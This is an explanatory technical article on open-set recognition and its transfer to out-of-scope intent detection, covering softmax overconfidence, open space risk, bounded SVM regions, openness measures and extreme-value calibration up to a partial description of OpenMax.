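# Open-Set Recognition and Its Transfer from Images to Short Text Requests

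## The open-set problem in images and in requests

Open-set recognition is the problem of sorting inputs into the classes a system learned in training while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Computer vision researchers formalised it in 2013 for photographs, where a network trained on ten kinds of animal will eventually be shown an eleventh. The same problem arises in software that takes requests in ordinary language. A bank's assistant, for example, supports a fixed list of actions, but customers don't know the list and sometimes ask for things that aren't on it. Researchers call the category of action behind a request its intent, and Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call a request out-of-scope when it falls under none of the supported intents. They also point out that of the two possible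 mistakes, one is more serious than the other. If the assistant wrongly rejects a request, the customer rephrases it, but if it wrongly accepts one, the customer gets an irrelevant answer or an unwanted action.

### How a closed-set classifier works

Image and text classifiers mostly share one design. An encoder, a neural network that developers usually pretrain on large amounts of general data, turns the input into a vector h, a list of several hundred numbers. The space in which these vectors lie is the feature space. A final layer then computes one score per class, z = Wh + b, with weights W and offsets b that training has adjusted on labelled examples. These scores are the logits, or activation vector. Softmax converts them into probabilities: for three classes,

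p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)),

and likewise for p₂ and p₃. The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability, and that largest probability is the softmax confidence.

A bank assistant might have three intents: report lost card, block card and transfer money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "my card's gone" gets the logits 4, 3 and −1. Softmax gives 0.73, 0.27 and about 0.005, so the output is "report lost card". If "what's the weather" gets −4, −7 and −6, every score is low, yet softmax gives 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11, and the output is again "report lost card", with more confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all of them changes nothing. It therefore discards the low level of all three scores, which was the one sign that no intent fits.

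The classifier must assign every request to one of its three intents, because its probabilities sum to one over those intents and it always outputs the most probable. The regions assigned to the three classes therefore cover the whole feature space, including large areas that contain no training requests. Open space risk, the founding concept of the field, measures how much of a class's region lies in these empty areas. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports that a classifier fine-tuned on one app's intents got every request wrong on a second app with different intents. Its final layer had no output for the new labels, so higher accuracy on the first app could not have helped.

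The obvious fix is to add a fourth class called "other". Larson and colleagues include this among their baselines, but they had difficulty collecting examples for it. They asked crowd workers for requests outside the supported intents, and only about 69% of the responses were actually outside them. Someone who knew all 150 intents in their dataset had to check the rest. Even a correctly labeled collection contains only the unknown requests that someone thought of.

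Five requests to the three-intent assistant vary in how hard they are to classify. "My card's gone" probably belongs to "report lost card", though the customer may mean theft and may want the card blocked too. "What's the weather" clearly belongs to no supported intent. "Can my son get a card" belongs to none either, but it shares its most informative word, "card", with two of them. "Block my card and send the money to my wife" contains two supported intents, so no single label is right. "It's not working" could concern the card, a transfer or the customer's phone, and the wording is not enough to tell which.

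### Neighbouring tasks

Several research communities study how a system can decline to answer, and their vocabularies overlap enough to mislead.

| Task | Starting point | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of several known classes; new classes may turn up in use | A known class, or "unknown" |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | A training distribution, sometimes with extra outlier data | A score for how foreign the input is, alongside the usual class label |
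| Anomaly detection | Examples of what is normal, as one undivided group | Normal or anomalous |
| Classification with a reject option | Labelled examples; every input belongs to one of the classes | A class, or an abstention |

Open-set recognition and OOD detection are the hardest pair to tell apart. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of all these fields, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that for classification the two are the same problem, studied with different experimental conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class. For example, one split in the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) trains a network on six of the ten handwritten digits and adds the other four at test time. OOD researchers train on one whole dataset and use other datasets as the unknown, and they often train on sample outliers too. Open-set researchers have tended to avoid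 such samples because they want guarantees that hold for any unknown.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead uses "open-set recognition" for the problem of new classes and "OOD detection" for the problem of changes in the look of the input. For an assistant, Yang and colleagues' focus on new classes is more useful. A customer who writes in slang still wants the card blocked, so an assistant that rejects the request because of the slang has failed. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also concentrates on new classes. Its formal goal for text is to learn, from training examples of K classes, a function that makes the fewest errors on test inputs with K + 1 labels, where the extra label covers every unknown class.

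Anomaly detection ignores the differences among known classes. In Yang and colleagues' example, a "not-hotdog" detector should flag steaks, rice and cats without distinguishing between kinds of hotdog. Developers can put such a detector in front of an ordinary classifier. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) applies this design to requests. One stage decides whether a request is in scope, and a closed-set classifier then picks the intent. This design is attractive because rejection remains a yes-or-no decision however many intents the assistant gains. However, in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of abstaining models, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues note that a filter that shares no information with the classifier cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes and often rejects less well as a result.

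Classification with a reject option is the oldest of the four, dating to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the modern statement of Chow's rule. A wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and a rejection costs a fixed amount c, smaller than one half. Let p be the true probability of the most likely class. Naming that class costs 1 − p on average and rejecting costs c, so rejecting whenever p is at most 1 − c minimizes the average cost. With c = 0.2, the system answers only when p exceeds 0.8.

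If the invented softmax figures replace the true probabilities, the rule rejects "my card's gone" at 0.73 and accepts "what's the weather" at 0.84 as a report of a lost card. Chow's proof is sound, but it concerns true probabilities over a complete list of classes, and the three-intent list has no class for the weather request. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) makes a related criticism, that the classical rule assumes full knowledge of the process behind the data. The rule therefore covers only aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain with unlimited data, and leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too few examples. The paper's alternative abstains when it estimates that regret is too high, where regret is the expected gap between the loss of the learned predictor and that of the best predictor possible with full knowledge.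 This brings the reject option closer to the open-set problem, since the predictor abstains where training data are scarce. But the list of labels stays fixed, so even the best predictor has no label for a question about the weather.

Hendrickx and colleagues separate the two reasons for abstaining. Ambiguity rejection applies when the classifier cannot tell which known class is right, for instance because the classes overlap. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike anything in training. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction for both. The procedure tries each label in turn, measures how unusual the input would be with that label compared with earlier examples, and keeps the label if the result is not too unusual. In their two-class setting, the classifier makes a prediction if one label remains,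 rejects the input as ambiguous if both remain, and rejects it as novel if neither does. For the bank's requests, the procedure might keep two labels for "my card's gone" and none for "what's the weather", and both results would be right. It might also keep two labels for "Block my card and send the money to my wife", but rejecting that request as ambiguous would be wrong because the customer wants both.

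### What changes when an input is unknown

An input can differ from the training data in what it means or in how it is presented. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, formalize this distinction for text. They assume that the representation of an input splits into two independent parts, semantic features and background features. The distribution of semantic features varies with the label, while that of background features does not. A semantic shift is a change in the semantic features, mainly through the arrival of new classes, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the background features but not the classes. Their example is a film-review classifier given book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but "movie" has become "book". For the bank, "yo my plastic's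 vanished" is a background shift and "can my son get a card" is a semantic shift.

Vision papers usually call background shift "covariate shift", and their formal definitions differ slightly. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in the probability of labels given inputs while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Taken literally, that excludes the ordinary case, because when users ask about the weather and no such questions were in training, the distribution of inputs changes too. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by noting that a change in which classes occur also changes the inputs.

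Unknown inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. Vision researchers commonly call an unknown "near" if only its class is new and "far" if its style has visibly changed too, as *COOkeD* (2025) does. Tests on near unknowns are harder, and *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds an even harder category, "adjacent", where known and unknown inputs overlap as much as possible, such as the same face with a different expression.

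Style doesn't work well for separating near from far unknowns in requests. Larson and colleagues crowdsourced their out-of-scope requests by the same method as the rest, so "how are my sports teams doing" reads just like a supported request. If "far" meant a change of style, hardly any request in their collection would be far. The distinction has to rest on subject matter, which the decomposition by Arora and colleagues allows. All three of the assistant's intents concern banking, so that topic doesn't help to choose among them and counts as background. "What's the weather" leaves that background and is a far unknown, while "Can my son get a card" stays inside it and is a near one. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) calls near unknowns of this type "in-domain but out-of-scope". If the bank added a weather intent, subject matter would help to separate the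 labels and would no longer be background, so whether a request is near or far depends on the list of supported intents as much as on the request.

### How researchers score rejection

Most rejection methods give each input a score, where a higher score indicates a known input, and compare that score with a threshold. Three evaluation measures recur, and here known inputs count as positives in all three.

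AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. If two known requests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the known request scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the calculation uses no threshold, AUROC is convenient for comparing methods but does not measure how a deployed assistant would behave. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the successor to the benchmark suite above, says that detection aims to minimise open space risk, but that researchers more often report AUROC because detection is a binary classification task.

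FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. If a threshold that accepts 95 of 100 supported requests also accepts 30 of 100 unsupported ones, FPR95 is 30%. Some papers reverse the roles of known and unknown inputs. Arora and colleagues' FAR95 sets the threshold to catch 95% of unknown inputs and counts the known inputs wrongly flagged.

Macro-F1 evaluates the whole system, including its threshold. For one class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of inputs given the class's label that belong to it) and recall (the share of inputs belonging to the class that get its label). Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes, with "unknown" as one more class. An assistant with F1 of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on its three intents and 0.4 on the unknown class has a macro-F1 of 0.75. The unknown class affects the average less when there are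 more intents. With 150 intents at 0.9 and the same 0.4 on the unknown class, macro-F1 is still about 0.90, so it helps to check the unknown class's F1 separately in any table of results.

### Four views of rejection

Researchers disagree about how a classifier should reject unknown inputs. Some would limit each class to a bounded region around its training examples. OpenMax, the best-known method that does this with extreme value statistics, models how far the outermost training examples of each class lie from its centre and uses this to add an "unknown" output to a network. Others hold that a network that separates the known classes well already gives unknown inputs noticeably lower scores. A more sceptical group argues that examples of known classes never determine what the unknown looks like, so every rejection rule depends on an assumption about it, which designers should choose openly.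 A fourth group would define what is known with written descriptions and have a language model judge whether a request fits any of them. The four groups also disagree about whether bounded regions and extreme value models are useful for text classifiers, whether distance between sentence vectors measures difference in meaning, whether every request has exactly one right label, and whether anyone can set a rejection threshold without examples of the unknown.

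## The case for bounding the region each class can claim

Computer vision researchers often use "classification" and "recognition" interchangeably, but *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) separates them. A classifier chooses among a given set of classes, while a recognition system must also be able to answer "unknown". Scheirer and colleagues quote two earlier researchers, who wrote that "each negative example is negative in its own way." One example in the paper is software that finds a single species of fish for biologists. The biologists can collect pictures of that species, but a collection of everything else would have the same gaps as the bank assistant's "other" class.

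Scheirer and colleagues propose limiting how far from a class's training examples a system may apply that class's label. A distant input might still belong to the class, but the training data give no evidence either way, so the researchers treat labeling it as a risk.

### The infinite half-space

The support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the time, has no such limit. A linear SVM for one class computes a score w·x + b from the feature vector x and accepts the input if the score is positive. Training picks w and b so that the plane where the score is zero separates the class from its counterexamples with the widest possible gap. Everything on the class's side of the plane, an infinite half-space, then counts as a member. The score keeps rising as an input moves away from the plane in the direction of w, however far it gets from the training examples. In the paper's illustration,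 an SVM separates dogs from frogs and birds, then labels a raccoon a dog because the raccoon lies on the dogs' side of the plane, beyond the dogs. Widening the gap doesn't help, because the gap lies between known classes and most of the feature space is not between them.

The final layer of a neural network has the same property. The boundary between two classes is the set of points where their logits are equal, which is again a plane. If a classifier has 150 intents and feature vectors of 768 numbers, a common length for text encoders, at most 149 planes border each intent's region. Enclosing a region in 768 dimensions takes at least 769 planes, so every intent's region is unbounded. A feature vector can move any distance in at least 619 independent directions without changing any softmax probability.

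### Open space risk

In learning theory, the ideal classifier minimizes expected loss over the true joint distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody knows that distribution, so developers minimize the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples, and usually assume that labels vary smoothly. Scheirer and colleagues point out that developers also know where the training examples are. There is no good basis for assigning a known label in open space, the region far from those examples.

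To turn this into a number, they appeal to the Principle of Indifference, the rule that alternatives deserve equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one. In open space, every label, known or unknown, would then be equally likely. But a constant probability cannot extend over an infinite space, because the total has to be one. They therefore enclose the training examples and the open space around them in a large ball S and work with relative volume. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts x as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere, and let O be the open space. Open space risk is

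R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

The numerator is the volume of open space that the classifier assigns to the class, and the denominator is all the volume it assigns to the class inside the ball. A risk of 0.9 means that nine tenths of the class's region lies far from any training example. Scheirer and colleagues then define open-set recognition as finding the function f that minimizes

R_O(f) + λ_r R_E(f),

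where R_E is the empirical risk and the constant λ_r sets how much it counts. They also allow hard limits, such as a maximum rate of false acceptances. The definition handles one class at a time and assumes that classes do not nest inside each other.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that a class's training examples fill a disc of radius 1 at the centre of a ball of radius 10, and that everything outside the disc is open space. The table compares the ratio for three regions that a classifier might assign to the class, each of which contains the whole disc.

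| Region assigned to the class | Area inside the ball of radius 10 | R_O, ball of radius 10 | R_O, ball of radius 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane whose edge touches the disc | 177.0 | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| Slab of width 2 | 39.9 | 0.92 | 0.992 |
| Disc of radius 1.5 | 7.1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The disc of training examples has an area of about 3.14, so the half-plane's risk is 1 − 3.14/177.0, and the other two risks are calculated the same way. All three classifiers make the same decisions on the training examples, so they have the same empirical risk. As the ball grows, the risks of the half-plane and the slab approach 1, while that of the larger disc stays the same. Only a bounded region has a risk that doesn't depend on the ball's arbitrary size.

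### The 1-vs-set machine

The 2013 paper's own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, accepts an input only if it falls in the slab between two parallel planes, A and Ω. Training starts with an ordinary linear SVM, which scores every training example. Plane A starts at the SVM's boundary, and plane Ω starts at the highest score of any positive example. An optimizer then moves the planes in or out, from one training example's score to the next, to lower the combined risk.

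Computing R_O for a given classifier may be intractable, so the optimizer uses a substitute. If t is the thickness of the slab and t⁺ the thickness needed to hold all the positive examples, the main part of the substitute is

t/t⁺ + t⁺/t.

The first fraction penalizes a slab that is too thick, and the second penalizes one that is too thin. Their sum is smallest when t equals t⁺, so if these were the only terms, the slab would fit the positive examples exactly. Two more terms cover the space next to each plane, and the user sets their weights because only the user can predict how open the problem will be.

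Scheirer and colleagues measure how open a problem is with a formula they call openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)).

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. With 50 training classes, those same 50 as target classes, and 75 test classes, openness is 1 − √(100/125), or about 0.11. Openness is 0 when there are no unknown classes.

The main experiment used training images from Caltech 256 and negative test images from ImageNet, so that classifiers could not rely on the quirks of a single dataset. The smaller version used each of 88 classes in turn as the class to recognize. Each classifier was trained on 70 images of its class and 14 from each of five others, then tested on 30 new positive images and 435 negatives drawn from all the other classes. A larger version used 212 classes and 6,330 negative images per test. Classifiers were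 compared by F-measure (the F1 score) because accuracy is misleading when negatives dominate. For example, a classifier that finds only one of 100 positive images but rejects all 100,000 negatives is 99.9% accurate.

The 1-vs-set machines had significantly higher F-measures than linear SVMs in all but one comparison. The version trained with negative examples also beat SVMs with curved boundaries in all but one. Every classifier did worse as openness rose. At the highest openness, 82%, with three negative classes in training, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than the SVM with curved boundaries.

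A smaller experiment, which tested verifying the identities of 12 people from their faces, isolates the effect better. The 1-vs-set machine and the linear SVM had similar F-measures when only those 12 people appeared in the test. When the researchers added strangers, raising openness to between 24% and 52%, the 1-vs-set machine scored much higher than the SVM. The second plane therefore helped where the theory predicts, although the experiment used the kind of hand-designed image features that neural networks have since replaced.

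The theory behind the slab is weaker than the results. Scheirer and colleagues argue that a slab of fixed thickness has zero open space risk, because its share of the ball's volume shrinks to nothing as the ball grows. That share does shrink. In the two-dimensional example, the empty part of the slab takes up about 12% of a ball of radius 10 and about 1% of a ball of radius 100. But their definition divides by the volume assigned to the class, not the volume of the ball, and on that definition the slab's risk approaches 1. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) also objects that the risk remains because the slab is still infinite. Scheirer and colleagues called the machine a first step and planned to move to classifiers with regions of bounded volume.

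### Probabilities that fall with distance

A year later, Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, extended the approach to nonlinear classifiers and to several classes at once. Their first change was to define open space precisely, as the part of the large ball S that lies outside every ball of a chosen radius r centered on a training example. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, identifies this step as the difficult part of using the theory, since a risk term is of little use until open space has a definition that permits computation.

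The second change was the compact abating probability (CAP) model, in which the probability of class membership falls, or abates, as a point moves away from the training data. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, restate the condition formally. A function A abates if for every point x there is a training example x* such that

0 < A(x) ≤ Ψ(d(x, x*)),

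where d is a distance and Ψ is a continuous, non-negative, decreasing function whose square has a finite integral. A itself may wobble as long as it stays under a ceiling that comes down with distance. "Compact" adds a cut-off beyond which the probability is zero. If a class's probability is exp(−d), for instance, a threshold of 0.2 accepts only inputs within about 1.6 of a training example, and a higher threshold accepts fewer.

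Softmax fails this condition even when the scores underneath it are distances. Bendale and Boult show this in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015) for the nearest class mean classifier, which represents each class by the average of its training vectors. If two class means are at −1 and 1 on a line and softmax is applied to minus half the squared distances, an input at the right-hand mean gets a probability of 0.88 for that class, and an input at 3, well outside both classes, gets 0.998. The probability rises as the input moves into open space, so no threshold on it can bound the region.

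Bendale and Boult also prove that a model can limit open space risk without being a CAP model. A weighted sum of functions that decrease with distance works too, provided the weights aren't negative, and so does such a sum computed after a linear transformation of the feature space. In each case, some threshold reduces open space risk to any desired level, including zero. They warn that if the transformation drops dimensions, a small risk in the reduced space may correspond to one in the original space that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions dropped. They also warn that at the threshold with zero risk, the classifier may generalize very little or not at all.

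The warning about generalization points to a gap in the objective. A classifier that accepts only inputs within r of a training example has zero open space risk by definition, and it also has zero empirical risk if no counterexample lies that close. Both terms are at their minimum whether r is large or tiny, so the objective doesn't help in choosing r. Yet r determines whether the bank's assistant accepts a customer's report of a lost card when the wording isn't in the training data.

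### When a kernel SVM is bounded

The 2014 classifier, the W-SVM, used an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares an input with stored training examples instead of measuring which side of a plane it is on. The kernel is K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). It equals 1 when the two vectors coincide and fades to 0 as they separate, at a speed set by γ. The SVM's score is

f(x) = Σ yᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

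where yᵢ is +1 for examples of the class and −1 for counterexamples, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the bias b. Since every kernel value fades with distance, it is tempting to conclude that the accepted region is always bounded.

*Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) proves that an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel does not always accept a bounded region. The SVM's score is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each stored training example, plus a bias b, and the SVM accepts an input when the score is positive. Far from all the training examples, the sum vanishes and the score approaches b. The SVM therefore rejects everything sufficiently far away if b is negative, which bounds the region it accepts, and accepts everything sufficiently far away if b is positive. For example, with one stored example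 of weight 1 and γ = 1, the SVM accepts inputs within about 1.1 of that example when b = −0.3, and accepts the entire space when b = 0.1. When b is exactly 0, the result depends on whether the sum approaches zero from above or below.

Their remedy adds a term λb to the quantity that SVM training minimizes, which pushes b downwards. Their parameter search also discards any model whose b isn't negative. They later called the method the Open-Set SVM. It works only with kernels that fall to zero with distance. They have no proof that settings chosen in the search will still give a negative b on the full training set, though the settings always did in their experiments.

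They also found that ordinary RBF SVMs usually have a negative b already when each one separates a single class from all the others together. When each SVM separates just two classes, only about half have a negative b. Their informal explanation is that counterexamples from many classes tend to surround the positive examples and close off the region. If so, an SVM that separates "block card" from 149 other intents is more likely to have a bounded region than one that separates it from "report lost card" alone.

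To test how much boundedness matters in practice, Mendes Júnior and colleagues compared the Open-Set SVM with eight other methods on nineteen datasets, making 3, 6, 9 or 12 classes known and drawing the known classes at random ten times. The Open-Set SVM ranked first on most measures. Two methods that fit extreme value distributions followed closely, and one of these, the PISVM, does not guarantee a bounded region. Since it does almost as well without the guarantee, much of the benefit probably comes from fitting the boundary tightly near the data, where most test inputs lie, and less from bounding the region. The W-SVM does have the guarantee, but Mendes Júnior and colleagues attribute this to a separate one-class SVM that serves as a first filter, not to its Weibull calibration.

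### What the volume ratio depends on

Scheirer and colleagues defined open space risk without saying how to measure distance or in which space. Bendale and Boult noted this in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), which introduced OpenMax. They argue for measuring the risk in feature space rather than pixel space because an attacker can make a network mislabel an image by changing it almost invisibly. The altered image is very close to a training image in pixel space, so a useful measure has to come from a layer of the network where the two are far apart. They chose the activation vector.

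This choice affects R_O even when it changes none of the classifier's decisions. Suppose the training examples of a class fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the classifier accepts everything from 0 to 2. Half the accepted interval is empty, so R_O is 0.5. If the next layer of the network squares its input, the training examples still fill the interval from 0 to 1, but the same accepted inputs now fill the interval from 0 to 4, so R_O is 0.75.

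The number of dimensions has a far larger effect, as a short calculation shows. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d, where d is the number of dimensions. If the training examples fill a ball of radius 1 and the classifier accepts a ball of radius 1 + m around the same centre, then

R_O = 1 − (1 + m)^(−d).

With a margin m of 1%, R_O is about 0.02 in two dimensions. In 768 dimensions, 1.01 to the power 768 is roughly 2,080, so R_O is above 0.999. A classifier that extends only 1% beyond its training data is very cautious, yet its risk is about as high as that of the half-plane in the example. To bring R_O below one half, the margin would have to be under 0.1%. R_O is therefore nearly constant for any margin that allows for new members of the class, and minimizing R_O + λ_r R_E amounts to minimizing errors on the training examples, as developers did before. The 1-vs-set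 machine used image features of several thousand numbers and avoided this problem only because its substitute for R_O compares thicknesses, which are not raised to the power d.

Scheirer and colleagues call their formula "only one theoretical possibility" and write that others may capture the idea more precisely, for example by including a loss function, class densities or prior probabilities. They preferred volume because the priors and distributions of unknown classes are unknown, so the alternatives would need more assumptions. That is a fair defence of the formula as a definition, and the contrast between bounded and unbounded regions holds in any number of dimensions. But giving equal weight to equal volumes is also an assumption, and in 768 dimensions it places almost all the weight at the outer edge of any region.

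Boult's laboratory later stopped requiring bounded risk. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, argue that modern networks satisfy the requirement automatically. When a network uses L2 normalization, which rescales vectors by their length, bounded inputs produce bounded features, so practically any algorithm can claim a bounded open space risk. That risk can still be large. If no feature vector could leave the ball of radius 10 in the example, the half-plane's risk would stay at 0.98. Their other reason is more damaging to the original idea, because they cite a suggestion that overlap between features is at least as big a problem in deep networks as distance. No limit on distance, however tight, would reject an unknown input that lands among the training examples of a known class.

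Jang and Kim kept the ratio but changed its terms. They think ball-shaped regions around training examples suit only a few older kinds of classifier, so for deep networks they define open space by the network's output. A point in the accepted region counts as open space if its score is lower than that of every training example of the class, with some allowance. This definition fits how networks compute and doesn't require calculating distances. However, it no longer addresses the concern that motivated the 2013 paper, because an input far from all the training data but with a very high score, like the raccoon beyond the dogs, does not count as open space.

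### Revisions of openness

In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) show that the openness formula can go negative. With 10 training classes, 3 of them targets, and 15 test classes, it gives 1 − √(20/18), or about −0.05, although five of the test classes are unknown. They argue that openness should depend only on the training and test classes, so they replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 0.11 in the same case. The two formulas agree when the target classes are the same as the training classes, as in the example with 50 of each.

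For the 2013 experiment, the original openness formula gives 82%, based on 3 training classes, 88 test classes and 88 target classes, since every class took a turn as the target. The revised formula gives 74% for the same setting, so percentages from papers that use different versions aren't comparable. Geng and colleagues describe their revision as only relatively more reasonable and invite better ones.

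Both versions of openness count classes and ignore how much the unknown classes resemble the known ones. For an assistant, even the count is uncertain, because out-of-scope requests don't come sorted into classes. Suppose testers send the three-intent bank assistant a batch of supported and unsupported requests. Openness is 0.18 if they sort the unsupported requests into 3 topics and 0.59 if they sort the same requests into 30 narrower ones, although the assistant's errors don't change.

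## The case for calibrating rejection with extreme value statistics

Minimizing open space risk does not determine how large each class's region should be. Scheirer, Boult and their coauthors set the size with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate how high a river might rise, even when their records contain no flood that high, and *Surprise* (2020) applies it to search results. A classifier can use it to estimate how far from the centre of a class a genuine member might lie, given the members in the training data.

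### The extreme value theorem

Averages of many independent measurements tend towards a normal distribution, almost regardless of how the single measurements vary. The extreme value theorem is the counterpart for maxima. Draw n independent values from some distribution, keep the largest, and repeat this many times. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles on a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, write all three as one formula, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

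G(z) = exp(−(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, for quantities such as financial losses, where values far beyond the previous record keep occurring. At ξ = 0 the formula gives the Gumbel distribution, for quantities such as normally distributed ones, whose tails thin out quickly but never end. A negative ξ gives the Weibull family, for quantities with an upper limit.

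A simple example shows why the maxima of a bounded quantity lead to a Weibull distribution. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest of 100 draws is usually around 0.99 and the largest of 1,000 around 0.999. The gap between the maximum and 1 exceeds g only if all n draws fall below 1 − g, which has probability (1 − g)^n. For large n, this is almost exactly exp(−ng), the simplest Weibull. If values are rarer or more common near the limit, the gap follows the general form exp(−(g/s)^α), where s is a scale and α depends on how fast the values thin out. A few distributions that thin out extremely fast lead to a Gumbel instead. With the signs reversed, the same reasoning covers minima, such as the smallest of many distances, which cannot fall below zero.

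The theorem describes the maximum of each batch, so applying it directly requires splitting the data into batches. *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017) lists this as a practical obstacle, along with having to choose among the three families beforehand. A companion theorem, which doesn't need batches, states that the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) with the same shape parameter ξ.

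Rejection depends on this tail more than on the average member of a class. Suppose the training requests for two intents both lie at an average distance of 2 from the centre of their class. Requests to block a card sound alike and lie between 1.8 and 2.2, while reports of lost cards, which often include a story, lie between 0.5 and 6. A new request at distance 4 would be very odd for "block card" but ordinary for "report lost card". Because the averages are equal, only the outermost examples show this difference. A developer can model these examples without knowing how the rest are distributed, because the tail always takes one of a few shapes.

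Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) reach the same conclusion from how the classifier works in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*. An SVM that stores few training examples supports accurate probability estimates only near its decision boundary, and the examples that determine this boundary are the extremes of their class.

### Weibull fits before OpenMax

Scheirer, Boult and two coauthors first applied the theorem to a recognition system's own scores in 2011, to predict from the scores alone whether the system's answer was right. They called this meta-recognition. When software compares a photograph with a gallery of faces, at most one person in the gallery is the right match, so nearly all the scores come from wrong matches. Meta-recognition fits a Weibull distribution to the highest of these and checks whether the top score stands out from them. If it doesn't,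 the top match is probably wrong too.

The Weibull-calibrated SVM, or W-SVM, of 2014 turned such fits into class probabilities. For each class it fits one Weibull to the lowest scores of the class's own training examples and another to the highest scores of the counterexamples. It then multiplies the two resulting probabilities, that the input belongs to the class and that it is not one of the counterexamples. Jain and colleagues dropped the fit to the counterexamples, because in an open set an input that resembles no known counterexample may still not belong to the class. Their PI-SVM uses only the class's own positive scores s and estimates the probability of inclusion as

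1 − exp(−((s − τ)/λ)^κ),

where τ, λ and κ are the location, scale and shape of a Weibull fitted to the scores closest to zero. In a repeat of the 2013 experiment with 88 classes, its F-measure was 12% to 22% higher than that of the 1-vs-set machine.

The theorem does not determine how many extreme values to fit. Jain and colleagues found that the choice between 5% and 20% of the data could change recognition accuracy by 15% to 20%, and that some models needed the smaller tail and others the larger. Cross-validation gave unstable results, so they set the tail size to 1.5 times the class's number of support vectors, the stored training examples that fix the SVM's boundary. This adjusts the tail size to the complexity of the boundary, but the rule has no direct equivalent for neural networks, which have no support vectors.

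*The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) fits a separate Weibull distribution for every training example. It halves the distances from that example to all examples of other classes, then fits the Weibull to the smallest of these values. The fitted distribution gives the probability that a new input at a given distance falls within the example's margin. A class's probability is the highest among its examples, and the method rejects the input if no class's probability exceeds a threshold.

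Vignotto and Engelke object that this gives isolated classes wide margins. In the bank's assistant, "report lost card" and "block card" are close together, so their margins are narrow, while "transfer money" is far from both and gets a wide one. A request to open a savings account could then fall inside the margin of "transfer money" only because no other known intent is nearby. They argue that the distance between two known classes gives no information about where an unknown one will appear.

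### OpenMax step by step

Bendale and Boult brought these ideas to neural networks. They argue that modelling the top score alone would not work because "fooling" images, artificial images that people cannot recognize as anything, get a very high score for some class. They instead use the whole activation vector, which includes the network's responses to related classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the score for "great white shark" and, to a lesser degree, the scores for whales and large fish. A fooling image for "hammerhead" raises that score without raising the related ones, so its activation vector lies far from those of real hammerheads.

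OpenMax works on a network that has finished training:

1. Run the training examples through the network and keep those it classifies correctly. For each class j, average their activation vectors to get the mean activation vector μⱼ.
2. Measure the distance from μⱼ to each of these examples and fit a Weibull to the 20 largest distances. This gives a cumulative distribution function (CDF), Fⱼ(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τⱼ)/λⱼ)^κⱼ), which is near 0 at distances that are common in the class and approaches 1 beyond its outermost members.
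3. For a new input, sort the scores and take the α highest, where α is 10 in the paper. For the class in rank i, measure the distance d from the input's activation vector to the class mean and compute the weight ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × F(d).
4. Multiply each of these α scores by its weight and leave the other scores alone.
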